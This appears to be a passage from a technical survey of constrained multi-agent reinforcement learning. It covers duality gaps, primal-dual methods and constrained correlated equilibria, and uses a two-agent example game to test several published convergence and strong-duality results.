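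It also helps to see how the gap depends on the threshold. For α between 0 and 1, the best reward from a product policy is

P(α) = max(3, 3 − 2√α + 3α).

P stays at 3 until α = 4/9 and then rises along a convex curve to 4. The multiplier method computes 3 + α, the straight line between the endpoints of P. The gap is largest at α = 4/9, where it equals 4/9, and is zero at α = 0 and α = 1. Paternain and colleagues' proof that there is no gap for a single agent requires P to be concave, which it is not here.

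### What a single run can certify

A gap somewhere in the problem does not make every answer from the method wrong. Suppose a policy π maximises the Lagrangian at some λ and turns out to be feasible. Then

Φ(π) = D(λ) − λ(α − C(π)) ≥ P(α) − λ(α − C(π)),

so π falls short of the best feasible policy by at most λ(α − C(π)), which is the price times the unused allowance. If the policy uses the whole allowance, or if λ is zero, it is optimal and the problem has no gap. For (1,1) at λ = 1, the bound is 1/2, and the true shortfall is about 0.086.

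This certificate requires a global maximiser of the Lagrangian, whereas learning methods for potential games typically guarantee only an equilibrium. At λ = 0, (1,1) is a feasible equilibrium of the priced game, but the global maximiser is (2,2). Applying the formula to (1,1) would wrongly give a shortfall of zero.

### How independence creates the gap

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the gap to the occupancy measures. They study teams that maximise the average of their members' rewards. For a single controller, the constrained problem is a linear program over occupancy measures d(s, a). For independent agents, they prove that one must add an equation for every state, joint action and agent m:

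d(s, a) · Σ d(s, a′) = [ Σ d(s, aₘ′, a₋ₘ) ] · [ Σ d(s, aₘ, a₋ₘ′) ],

where each sum runs over the primed actions. The equations express that agent m's action is independent of the others' actions in every state the process visits. With two agents and two actions each, they reduce to

d(1,1) d(2,2) = d(1,2) d(2,1) in every state.

The policies "always (1,1)" and "always (2,2)" both satisfy this equation, since both sides are zero. Their average violates it, because the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The quadratic equations therefore make a convex set nonconvex, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for linear programs with such constraints.

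This difficulty arises only when agents act independently and also face a cost constraint. There are no such equations for a single agent. If several agents have no cost constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal, and it satisfies the equations automatically.

The same observation implies that a team's duality gap is exactly what the team would gain from a common signal. Once the multipliers are fixed, the team faces an unconstrained problem, so a deterministic policy is optimal and a common signal would not help. The dual function is therefore the same with and without correlation. With correlation, the team is in effect a single controller and has no gap, so the multiplier method computes the value of the best correlated policy. In the two-agent game, the gap is the difference between the 3.5 that the coin policy earns and 3.086.

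A modeller can test whether the gap is zero by solving the single controller's linear program, which is easy if the number of joint actions is manageable. If one of its solutions satisfies the product equations, the gap is zero and the policy recovered from that solution is also optimal for independent agents. If the solver returns a solution that fails the equations, another solution may still satisfy them, so the failure proves there is a gap only if the solution is unique.

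Chen and colleagues' own example has a larger gap. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 1/2, and earn 1 whenever they match. They must also match on each of the two actions often enough: the expected discounted number of matches on 0 must be at least 1/8, and so must the number of matches on 1. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing 0, the problem is to maximise

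2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), with 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8.

The best independent policies are p = q = 1/4 and p = q = 3/4, which earn 5/4. With a common coin the agents always match and earn 2, so the gap is 3/4. The best multipliers are both zero, because agents with a coin can meet the two requirements without giving up any reward. The multipliers thus give no hint that the constraints are costly for independent agents. (The policies here may not depend on time. If they could, both agents could choose 0 at the fourth step and 1 at all others, which also earns 2.)

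### Convergence bounds that include the gap

The usual way to find the multipliers is a primal-dual algorithm. In each round, it first finds a policy that nearly maximises the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. It then raises the multiplier of each constraint that this policy violates and lowers the others, keeping every multiplier between zero and a cap. After T rounds, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

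Chen and colleagues analyse this algorithm for a team with duality gap Δ. If some product policy satisfies constraint k with slack δₖ, they set the cap for that constraint to

λₖ,max = 2/(δₖ(1 − γ)) + 2Δ/δₖ.

Their theorem shows that the expected reward falls short of that of the best feasible product policy by at most a term of order 1/√T, so the shortfall vanishes with more rounds. It also shows that the sum of the expected violations, each multiplied by its cap, is at most a term of order 1/√T plus 2Δ, so more rounds need not remove the violations.

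The second bound is too low, as the paper's own example shows. In every round the agents either both choose 0 or both choose 1, so they miss one of the two requirements by 1/8. The policy p = q = 1/2 meets both with slack 3/8, which gives caps of (4 + 1.5)/0.375 ≈ 14.7. The weighted violation is therefore 14.7/8 ≈ 1.83 in every round, while the bound approaches 2Δ = 1.5.

The proof misuses a comparison multiplier. The inequality holds for any multiplier that stays fixed over all rounds, but the proof picks a new one in each round, depending on whether that round's policy violates the constraint. With a fixed multiplier, the same argument proves a weaker statement, which bounds how much the average over rounds violates the constraint. In the example, the agents alternate between the two choices, so they easily meet both requirements on average, though no single round meets both.

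If the algorithm returns one policy and the agents keep using it, they experience the violation of that policy, not of the average. Running the algorithm longer would not make that policy feasible, because the exact maximiser is infeasible here whatever the multipliers are.

### Learning without multipliers

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that never forms a Lagrangian. In each round, the agents estimate the constraint values in random order. If they find a constraint violated by more than a tolerance, they spend the round improving it. Otherwise they improve the reward. Each agent m updates its own policy by

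πₘ(a | s) ← πₘ(a | s) exp(η Qₘ(s, a)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Here η is the step size, and Qₘ(s, a) is the expected future value of the chosen objective if agent m takes action a now and everyone otherwise follows the current policies. The joint policy is always a product policy, because each agent updates its own policy separately.

The error bound for this method does not contain Δ, but it contains an advantage gap instead. An advantage is the gain from taking a given action now instead of following the current policy. The advantage gap ζ is the largest possible difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the individual agents' advantages. For M agents, the bound on both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation has order

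√(M / (T(1 − γ)⁵)) + ζ/(1 − γ)²,

where ζ refers to the reward in the first case and to the constraints in the second. The advantage gap is zero exactly when the value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action.

In the two-agent game, the difference for the cost is (x − p)(y − q), where x and y equal 1 for action 2 and 0 for action 1. If both agents currently play action 1, neither can raise the cost alone, but they raise it by 1 if both switch to action 2. So ζ = 1, the maximum possible cost, and the bound guarantees nothing. Collision costs generally have this problem, since a collision requires at least two agents.

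The method can still work when its bound is uninformative. In the matching example, Chen and colleagues prove that it ends up feasible and close to p = q = 1/4 from a range of starting policies. In their simulation with a step size of 0.001, it did so from all five starting points and became feasible after about 2,500 rounds. The primal-dual algorithm kept switching between the two infeasible choices.

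A second example reverses the ranking. The agents now earn a reward only when both choose 0, and the expected discounted number of matches must be at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both should always choose 0. The primal-dual algorithm finds this solution in its first round, because always choosing 0 maximises the Lagrangian at every multiplier. The other method fails if it starts with p + q = 1. Each agent then moves towards the other's current preference at the same speed, so p + q remains 1 and the expected discounted number of matches never exceeds 1.

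However, a slight change to such a start changes the outcome. With small steps, agents that start just above the line p + q = 1 reach the optimum, while those that start just below it end up choosing 1 almost always, which is feasible but earns almost nothing. The greater practical risk is therefore that the agents settle on the wrong way of matching, rather than that they remain infeasible.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on a 4 × 4 grid, where two agents start on the same square and head for the same target. Their shared start counts as one collision, and the first threshold allowed only that collision. The optimal policy sends the agents along two separate paths, so it is deterministic and the gap is zero. The primal-dual algorithm reached the optimal value of −2.67 within 3 rounds, and the method without multipliers reached it within 70. An older actor-critic method, which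 takes only one gradient step per round, settled at about −4.5.

The first threshold leaves no slack, since no policy can avoid the initial collision. The convergence theorem for the primal-dual algorithm therefore doesn't cover this success. When Chen and colleagues loosened the threshold to 1.1 collisions, the gap became positive. Their two methods still reached nearly optimal rewards, but all three methods became less stable and occasionally violated the constraint.

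### Does the strong Slater condition close the gap?

Feng and colleagues knew of the counterexample by Alatur and colleagues and proposed the strong Slater condition to exclude such cases. They claim in Theorem 1 that strong duality, meaning a gap of zero, holds for every Markov potential game with a shared constraint that satisfies this condition. However, the counterexample, which is the two-agent game itself, satisfies it. Either agent can bring the cost to zero by never playing action 2, which leaves a margin of 1/2, yet the gap is √2 − 1. The theorem is therefore false as stated. It also fails in the setting Feng and colleagues use, with discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. If the agents repeat the game forever with policies that depend only on the state, all rewards, costs and thresholds grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and so do the margin and the gap.

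The faulty step is in their Appendix A. The proof describes each policy by the probabilities it gives to whole sequences of states and actions, then uses a minimax theorem to swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over multipliers. The theorem requires the set of these distributions to be convex. Contrary to item 3 of the appendix, the set is not convex for product policies, because no product policy produces the average of "always (1,1)" and "always (2,2)".

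Feng and colleagues adapted the proof from Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), who studied correlated equilibria. In that setting, agents may correlate their actions, so the average of two distributions also belongs to an allowed policy. The step is invalid when policies must be product policies, as Feng and colleagues require in their definition of an equilibrium. A search of arXiv found no correction or reply, though one may exist elsewhere.

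The strong Slater condition does guarantee a zero gap for each agent separately when the others' policies are fixed, because each agent then faces a single-agent problem with slack. For example, if q = 1/√2 and λ = 3 − √2, agent 1's Lagrangian equals 3 − q + λ/2 ≈ 3.086 for every p. This is also the best reward agent 1 can achieve within the constraint, so its own problem has no gap.

*Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the condition in this separate form to describe equilibria among robots with noisy linear dynamics and shared constraints. But it notes that the condition seems too strong for this setting, because each robot would need a strictly safe response to anything the others might do.

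One can use the multiplier 3 − √2 to confirm that p = q = 1/√2 is an equilibrium, but the agents cannot find this point by jointly maximising the Lagrangian with that multiplier, because the joint maximum is at (1,1). Feng and colleagues' convergence proof also uses duality for one agent at a time, so the counterexample to Theorem 1 does not by itself refute their algorithm.

### Positive results for teams

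Several works prove strong duality for cooperative teams or successfully use multipliers for them. They differ in which policies they allow and how much error they accept.

*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) concerns teams whose members receive different, incomplete observations of the environment. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) proves that the duality gap is zero for such teams when costs are bounded and discounted, each agent has finitely many actions, and the possible observations can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It uses this result to build a learning method in which the agents train together and then act separately.

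The two-agent game is a simple team of this kind, so the result can hold only if the agents may randomize jointly. Khan and Subramanian (2025) confirm in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* that strong duality generally requires joint randomization. In this work, "decentralized" describes what the agents know while they act. They may still use a common random draw before the start to select a complete plan for the team, and each agent then follows its part using its own observations.

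The same work shows that a team can achieve more by sharing its randomness, but not by randomizing earlier. If each agent privately draws a complete plan before the start, the team can achieve exactly the same occupancy measures as when each agent randomizes at every step. In the two-agent game, two private coins tossed in advance still give only product policies, while a single shared coin gives the policy that earns 3.5.

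#### Large populations

Another approach replaces a large team by an infinite population. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, consider N identical agents that all use the same policy and affect one another only through the fractions of agents in each state and taking each action. They bound the error from treating the population as infinite by a term of order

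(√|X| + √|U|)/√N,

where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and actions of one agent. To ensure that a policy computed for the infinite population is also feasible for N agents, they first tighten the cost threshold by an amount of the same order.

This error is separate from the duality gap, which need not shrink as the population grows. Suppose that at every step, each member of a large population plays the two-agent game with another member chosen at random. If everyone plays action 2 with probability p, the average reward is 3 − 2p + 3p² and the average cost is p². The best feasible p is again 1/√2, and the dual value is again 3.5.

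Mondal and colleagues solve the infinite-population problem with a primal-dual algorithm that searches only for policies that don't change over time. They justify this restriction by treating the problem as a constrained one with a single agent. But in the pairing example, such a policy can't exceed 3.086 per step, while a policy that varies over time can approach the higher value if the discount factor is close to 1. Reducing the population to one representative agent doesn't restore the single-agent guarantee, because the rewards still depend on what the rest of the population does at the same time.

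The error bound has a related problem. Its proof needs the best N-agent reward to be a concave function of the threshold, and takes this from a result by Paternain and colleagues for a single controller. The bound can fail in a one-step game where a fraction x of the agents play action 2, the reward is x, and the cost is (1 − x)(4x − 1) with a threshold of zero. Any number of agents can earn 1 at a cost of exactly zero if they all play action 2. But after any tightening of the threshold, an infinite population must keep x below 1/4. The error therefore exceeds 3/4 for every N, although the bound goes to zero as N grows.

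One-step games correspond to a discount factor of zero, which the theorem allows. The example is less damaging when the discount factor is positive, because the population can create the necessary slack by playing action 1 at one late step, where it loses little reward.

In the experiment by Mondal and colleagues, firms decided whether to invest in quality, subject to a cap on average investment costs. The approximation error fell as the number of firms grew, and the costs stayed below the cap. But each firm's cost depended only on its own decision, so the constraint did not contain the product terms that cause trouble in the two-agent game.

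#### Independent agents that accept a gap

In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei keep product policies and accept that the duality gap may be positive. Each agent maintains its own estimate of the multipliers and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. Under their assumptions, these estimates converge to a common value, and the policies converge to an equilibrium point of the learning process. If the final multipliers lie strictly inside their allowed range, the policies at that point satisfy the constraints.

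Kahe and Kebriaei also bound the difference between the optimal value and the Lagrangian at that point. The bound is the sum of the duality gap, the errors from approximating the policies, and the largest allowed values of the multipliers. They cap each multiplier at (1 + Δ)/δ, where δ is the slack in the constraint. All costs lie between 0 and 1, so δ is at most 1 and the bound is at least 1. The objective also lies between 0 and 1, so the bound doesn't distinguish a good final policy from a bad one.

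The two-agent game shows what an equilibrium point can mean here. Suppose the agents start at (2,2) with λ = 0 and adjust their policies much faster than the multiplier, as in this method. The cost is too high, so λ rises, but neither agent wants to switch alone until λ exceeds 2. Both then move to action 1, and λ falls back to zero. They stay there because switching alone would lower the reward from 3 to 2.

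The agents thus end at a feasible equilibrium only 0.086 below the best product policy, but they violate the constraint until λ exceeds 2. This sudden switch also breaks one of the method's convergence assumptions, that the policy the agents settle on varies continuously with the multipliers.

Kahe and Kebriaei tested their method on a market with five producers and a limit on the average price. The producers' multipliers converged to a common value, and the constraint violation stayed near zero during training. Kahe and Kebriaei did not compare the final policy with the best feasible one, so the experiment does not show how much reward the producers gave up.

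## Learning with multipliers when agents correlate or alternate

The duality gap in the two-agent game disappears if the agents use a common signal to choose which pair to play, or if they alternate between (2,2) and (1,1) each round. Multipliers are therefore more useful to agents that correlate or alternate, although some of the published guarantees are too strong.

### Why aim for a correlated equilibrium

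Constrained Markov games include ordinary two-agent matrix games, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a short program describes a huge network of one-way paths by giving each point's predecessor and successor. Given one point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. The given path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in the class quickly, and nobody has found one. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, write that no polynomial-time algorithm can exist, which is widely believed but unproven.

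Correlated equilibria are easier to find, at least without constraints. In a finite-horizon Markov game, one can find them by working backwards from the last step and solving a linear program for each state, as McMahan's algorithm does for anytime constraints.

This advantage disappears if the policy cannot depend on time. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis et al., 2022) shows that stationary coarse correlated equilibria of discounted games are intractable to compute even approximately, and even with only two agents who take turns.

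### Which deviations count

Chen, Ma and Zhou describe an agent's deviation from a correlated policy by a modification φᵢ, which takes the history so far and the recommended action and returns a probability distribution over the actions to play instead. Let φᵢ∘π be the joint policy that results when agent i applies φᵢ to π. In symbols, a constrained correlated equilibrium is a feasible joint policy π such that

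Vᵢ(φᵢ∘π) ≤ Vᵢ(π)

for every agent i and every modification that keeps agent i's constraints satisfied.

In *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), Hakami and Dehghan used an earlier definition, which applies ordinary correlated equilibrium to the game with multipliers. Chen, Ma and Zhou point out that a policy can meet this definition without being feasible. For example, in the two-agent game with λ = 1, always playing (2,2) meets the definition, although its cost is twice the threshold.

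Without constraints, it is enough to check deterministic modifications, which replace each recommended action by one fixed action. Chen, Ma and Zhou prove that this is no longer enough with constraints. To see why, suppose each agent in the two-agent game independently plays action 2 with probability 0.6, which earns 2.88 at a cost of 0.36. Agent 1 has four deterministic rules:

| Agent 1's rule | Reward | Cost |
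|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendation | 2.88 | 0.36 |
| Do the opposite | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Always play 1 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Always play 2 | 3.20 | 0.60 |

The only profitable rule is infeasible. But if agent 1 draws "always play 2" with probability 7/12 and otherwise follows the recommendation, it earns about 3.07 at a cost of exactly 1/2. The original policy is therefore not an equilibrium.

Ni and colleagues prove that in finite-horizon games, when the policy depends only on the step and the state, two simpler kinds of deviation are as powerful as the general kind. The first uses modifications that ignore the history, and the second randomly draws one deterministic rule before the run and follows it until the end. The first kind makes an equilibrium easy to check. With the others' behaviour fixed, agent i faces a constrained Markov decision process whose state is the original state together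 with the recommended action, so a linear program over occupancy measures finds the best feasible modification. The second kind is more useful in proofs than in computation because the number of rules grows exponentially, reaching 2²⁰⁰ with two actions, ten states and ten steps.

Constraints can also create equilibria. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, show that a constrained correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium of the game without constraints. For example, the point p = q = 1/√2 is an equilibrium only because of the threshold.

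It also matters whose constraints a deviation must satisfy. Chen, Ma and Zhou's formal definition requires it to satisfy every agent's constraints, but their analysis considers only those of the deviating agent. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) corrected the same point in their own definition, in *Constrained Phi-Equilibria*, after its first publication. The two versions agree when the agents share constraints, but not when each agent has its own. For example, if only agent 1 has the constraint pq ≤ 1/2, all the equilibria on the curve pq = 1/2 remain equilibria only if agent 2's deviations must satisfy it too.

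### Existence

Every constrained Nash equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium, because an agent that modifies its own independent choices merely switches to another policy. The strong Slater condition therefore guarantees that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists.

Ni and colleagues give an example in which each agent has its own constraint, the strong Slater condition fails, and no equilibrium exists. Two agents each pick 1 or 2, and both get a reward of 1 if they play (1,2) and 0 otherwise. Agent 1's constraint requires them to play (1,1) at least half the time, and agent 2's requires (1,2) at least a third of the time. In any feasible policy, agent 2 can gain by always playing 2. This turns every (1,1) into (1,2), which breaks agent 1's constraint but not agent 2's. Ni and colleagues conclude that the strong Slater condition is necessary when agents have their own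 constraints. But some games that violate the condition do have equilibria, so the example shows only that an equilibrium may not exist without it.

If both requirements were shared constraints, playing (1,1) and (1,2) half the time each would be an equilibrium, because agent 2 could no longer replace (1,1) with (1,2). For shared constraints, Ni and colleagues propose a weaker condition that requires no slack. Whenever a policy meets some threshold exactly, each agent must be able to choose randomly among all its deterministic rules, giving each a positive probability, and still satisfy the constraints. In their example, two agents have two actions each, and each of the four joint actions must occur at least a quarter of the time. Only the uniform distribution is feasible, so there is no slack. An agent that chooses among its four rules with equal probability leaves this distribution unchanged,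 so the condition holds, and the only feasible policy is trivially an equilibrium.

Their Theorem 4.3 states that this condition is sufficient for existence, but the proof has a gap. For each joint policy, it constructs one set of improved policies per agent, then applies Kakutani's theorem to the union of these sets. Kakutani's theorem requires convex sets, and a union of convex sets need not be convex. A fixed point also need not be an equilibrium, because it may belong to only one agent's set. For example, the feasible joint policy that agent 1 likes best always belongs to agent 1's set, even if agent 2 would gain by deviating from it. The theorem may still be true, but proving it would require a different argument.

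For one-shot games, Boufous and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists if the feasible distributions form a compact, convex set. Their result needs no slack either, but Ni and colleagues note that it covers only deterministic deviations, which makes the equilibrium notion weaker.

### The algorithm of Chen, Ma and Zhou

Chen, Ma and Zhou look for a constrained correlated equilibrium with a primal-dual algorithm like the one for teams, except that each round solves for an equilibrium instead of a joint maximum. There is one multiplier λᵢⱼ for each constraint of each agent, and all of them start at zero. Each of the T rounds has two steps:

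- Find an approximate correlated equilibrium πₜ of the unconstrained game in which agent i's reward is rᵢ − Σⱼ λᵢⱼcᵢⱼ. No agent may be able to gain more than ε by a modification.
- Replace each multiplier by λᵢⱼ + η(Cᵢⱼ(πₜ) − αᵢⱼ), or by zero or a fixed cap if the result is outside that range.

At the end, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

The analysis assumes that rewards and costs are bounded. It also assumes that, for any joint policy, each agent has a modification that meets its constraints with some slack ξ, which is 1/2 in the two-agent game. The step size η is 1/√T. The cap is twice the largest value the optimal multiplier can have, or 2Hr/ξ, where r is the largest reward per step.

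Chen, Ma and Zhou prove that there is no duality gap, but only for one agent at a time. They fix a joint policy π and consider agent i's search for the best feasible modification. Each modification produces a probability distribution over complete runs, and the expected reward and costs are linear in that distribution. The agent can average the distributions of two modifications φ and φ′ by mixing the modifications after each history, with weights proportional to the probability of that history under each, so the possible distributions form a convex set. The set is also closed and bounded, so a minimax theorem gives a zero gap.

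A common signal closes the team's duality gap by letting the agents average over joint policies. The fair coin between (1,1) and (2,2) earns a reward of 3.5, which equals the dual value.

To solve the unconstrained games, Chen, Ma and Zhou suggest V-learning, a decentralized method in which each agent estimates how valuable each state is and learns from its own experience which actions to take there. V-learning needs on the order of H⁵|S||A|²/ε² samples, where |A| is the size of the largest individual action set. With a number of rounds of order H⁴/ε², the total is of order

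H⁹|S||A|²/ε⁴.

The number of joint actions does not appear in this bound. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but |A| is only 5. But the power of H is probably too low, because the calculation treats the largest reward after subtracting the penalties as a constant, although the cap on the multipliers grows with H. If the rewards per step and the slack stay fixed as H grows, including this growth in the calculation gives H¹¹.

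Theorem 3 of the same work states that, for the returned policy, the expected gain from the best feasible modification and the expected constraint violation are both at most of order ε + 1/√T. A run on the two-agent game shows that the bound on constraint violation is false.

### A run on the two-agent game

Feng and colleagues adapted this algorithm to potential games with a shared constraint. In each round, their version finds a Nash equilibrium instead of a correlated equilibrium, and it uses one multiplier for all agents. In the two-agent game, both versions can produce the same run.

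Suppose the solver always returns the best equilibrium of the game with multiplier λ. The pair (1,1) has value 3 and (2,2) has value 4 − λ, so the solver returns (2,2) when λ ≤ 1 and (1,1) when λ > 1. Playing (2,2) exceeds the threshold by 1/2, which raises λ by η/2, while playing (1,1) falls 1/2 below it, which lowers λ by η/2.

With T = 400 rounds, η is 0.05, and each round changes λ by 0.025. The agents play (2,2) for the first 40 rounds while λ climbs from 0 to 1. In round 41 they play (2,2) again, which takes λ to 1.025. In round 42 they play (1,1), and λ returns to 1. They keep alternating between (2,2) and (1,1) until the end, so they play (2,2) in 220 of the 400 rounds.

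More rounds bring the average cost closer to the threshold, but about half of the rounds still exceed it by 1/2. The table compares the mean violation, counting rounds below the threshold as zero, with the bound in Theorem 2 of Feng and colleagues:

| Rounds T | Average cost | Mean violation | Bound of Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.8125 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.1625 |
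| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.2505 | 0.01625 |

In this game, the largest reward is 4, the largest cost is 1 and the margin in the strong Slater condition is 1/2, so λ is capped at 16. With the standard step size and an exact solver, the bound is therefore 16.25/√T. The mean violation is 1/4 + 1/(2√T), which never falls below 1/4 and is about 15 times the bound after a million rounds.

Theorem 3 of Chen, Ma and Zhou fails in the same run. It bounds the mean violation after each violation is divided by the slack. In this game, that division doubles the mean to about 1/2, but the theorem's bound is 8.5/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the mean is 0.51 and the bound is 0.085.

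Both proofs contain the error already noted in the later bound by Chen, Huang and Zhou for cooperative teams. The comparison multiplier must stay the same in all rounds (Lemma 6 of Feng and colleagues), but Lemma 8 chooses it separately for each round.

With a fixed multiplier, the argument bounds only the average cost over all rounds, which in the run exceeds the threshold by exactly 1/√T. Alatur and colleagues state their guarantee for the single-agent version of the algorithm in this weaker form.

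Feng and colleagues also propose to choose the output with weights that favour later rounds. Round t, counting from zero, gets weight log(t + 1), and the update of λ changes accordingly. They expect this to reduce the violation by a factor of log T, but it does not help in the two-agent game. With T = 10,000, λ takes about 1,460 rounds to reach 1 instead of 200, and the weighted mean violation is about 0.29. The expected improvement also does not follow from their Theorem 2. One term in the bound contains the sum of log t · log(1 + 1/t), which they treat as bounded but which grows like (log T)²/2. The theorem therefore gives a rate of log T/√T, which is worse than the rate without weights.

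The outcome also depends on the solver. Suppose it returns (2,2) until λ = 2, when that pair stops being an equilibrium, and (1,1) from then on. The mean violation is about 2/√T, well within the bound, but the agents end up with a reward of 3. The theorems allow any solver that finds an approximate equilibrium, so one solver for which they fail is enough to refute them.

### When the average is an equilibrium

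No single round of the run is satisfactory, but the average of all the rounds is close to the coin policy, which is a constrained correlated equilibrium. To use the average, agents would need a common signal that selects a round afresh before each run.

Take a shared constraint with cost C. If πₜ is an equilibrium of the game with multiplier λₜ, then for every deviation φ by agent i,

Vᵢ(φ∘πₜ) − Vᵢ(πₜ) ≤ λₜ [ C(φ∘πₜ) − C(πₜ) ].

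If the multipliers stay close to a common value λ, averaging this over all rounds shows that the average gain is at most about λ times the difference between the deviation's average cost and the current average cost. A feasible deviation has an average cost of at most α, so its gain is at most about λ times the unused allowance. In the run, the multipliers stay near 1 in almost every round and the agents use the whole allowance, so neither agent can gain much from any feasible deviation.

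An average of equilibria with different multipliers may not be an equilibrium. Suppose a signal selects "always (1,1)" with probability 1/4 and the equilibrium p = 1/2, q = 1 otherwise. The agents then play (1,1) with probability 1/4 and (1,2) and (2,2) with probability 3/8 each, which earns 3 at a cost of 3/8. If agent 1 plays action 2 a third of the time when recommended action 1, the reward rises by 1/6 and the cost rises to exactly 1/2. Agent 1 can gain this way because the mixture lets it use the slack that (1,1) leaves in the constraint. Its multiplier is 0 at (1,1), where the constraint is slack, and 2 at the other equilibrium.

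Bernasconi and colleagues found this lack of convexity with a similar example and used it to criticise the guarantee by Chen, Ma and Zhou, which bounds the gain from deviating only in expectation over the rounds. A game with one agent shows the weakness of such a bound. Suppose the agent may take a shortcut with reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost threshold is 1/2. The algorithm alternates between a policy that always takes the shortcut and one that never does. In the rounds without the shortcut, the agent could gain 1/2 by taking it half the time. In the other rounds, the best feasible policy earns 1/2 less than the current, infeasible one, so the gain is −1/2. The expected gain is close to zero, but neither policy is near the feasible optimum.

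### What can be computed efficiently

Bernasconi and colleagues study one-shot games in which each agent has a set Φ of permitted modifications to its recommended action. A constrained Phi-equilibrium is a feasible joint distribution from which no agent can gain by a modification in its set that satisfies the agent's own constraints. It is a constrained correlated equilibrium if Φ contains all modifications, and a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium if Φ contains only those that ignore the recommendation. Under a Slater-type condition, a constrained Phi-equilibrium exists, again by the Altman–Shwartz theorem.

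Without constraints, a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that when agents have constraints, it is NP-hard, for any fixed fraction κ > 0, to find an approximate equilibrium that achieves at least κ times the best possible value of a given linear objective. The permitted error is (κ/s)², where s is the number of actions per agent.

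Two restrictions make the problem tractable for a fixed number of agents. If the number of constraints or actions is also fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with the best objective value. It attaches multipliers to the constraints that define feasible deviations and searches over a grid of multiplier values to handle the lack of convexity. If each agent's constraints depend only on its own strategy, as with a bidder's budget in some auctions, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact optimum.

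Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bernasconi, Castiglioni, Celli and Farina that computing even one constrained correlated equilibrium, without optimising anything, is intractable when agents have their own constraints. They leave open whether shared constraints are easier. Chen, Ma and Zhou had introduced this equilibrium concept as one that can be computed in polynomial time. Their sample bound doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because the policy their algorithm returns need not be an approximate equilibrium.

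Learning is easier if an agent's feasible set does not depend on what the others do. For this case, Bernasconi and colleagues give a decentralized method based on regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned with the best feasible deviation in hindsight. If every agent's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of the joint actions approach an equilibrium. The agents need no common signal because their shared history of play creates the correlation.

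*Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* (2023) extends this idea to agents that don't know their feasible sets. In each round, the agents see a context, choose actions and observe the resulting rewards and constraint values. The method assumes that similar choices have similar outcomes, so an agent can also learn from each observation about actions it hasn't tried. Its regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation goes to zero. In the run above, by contrast, the total violation grows like T/4. If all agents learn this way, their play approaches a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium for games with contexts.

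### Alternating instead of tossing a coin

Agents without a common coin can still use the whole sequence of policies from the multiplier method, in order. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das and colleagues develop this approach for long-run average rewards and costs. For a given set of multipliers, they call the unconstrained game with penalties the Lagrangian game. The agents repeat three steps:

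- They use any available solver to find a stationary Nash equilibrium of the Lagrangian game.
- They play it for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, and record the costs.
- They raise or lower the multipliers according to how far the recorded costs were above or below the thresholds.

The output is the entire sequence of these equilibria, not any single one. The sequence is a nonstationary policy, whose action probabilities depend on time, and it is a product policy at every step. Das and colleagues show that its long-run costs satisfy the constraints with probability 1 and that it is an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium among nonstationary policies.

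In the two-agent game, the agents eventually alternate between (2,2) and (1,1), spending one epoch on each. Their average reward and average cost are the same as with the coin. Neither agent can gain by deviating, because each is already playing its best action against the other's current one. All agents can compute the current multiplier from the shared costs, so they can use it to coordinate instead of the coin.

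This approach suits constraints that only matter over long periods. In an example from the same work, two hunters can each catch a hare alone but can only catch a stag together, and they must rest for a certain fraction of their time. It doesn't matter much if they hunt for one whole epoch and rest in the next. But if the constraint is a limit on collisions and each epoch lasts a month, alternating like this would exceed the limit in half of the months.

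The averaged inequality also applies to deviations that change over time, but again only if the multipliers stay close to a common value. Suppose they swing slowly between 0.2 and 1.8, and the other agents' behaviour changes with them, so that a shortcut with cost 1 gives agent 1 a reward of 0.5 when the multiplier is low and 1.5 when it is high. In each Lagrangian game, agent 1 takes the shortcut only when the multiplier is low, but it would earn more at the same average cost by doing the opposite. Users of the method should therefore check that the multipliers settle near a common value.

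The method also does not avoid the hardness of computing Nash equilibria, because it needs a solver for the Lagrangian games. Das and colleagues leave the running time as an open question and point to potential games and zero-sum games, for which efficient solvers exist.

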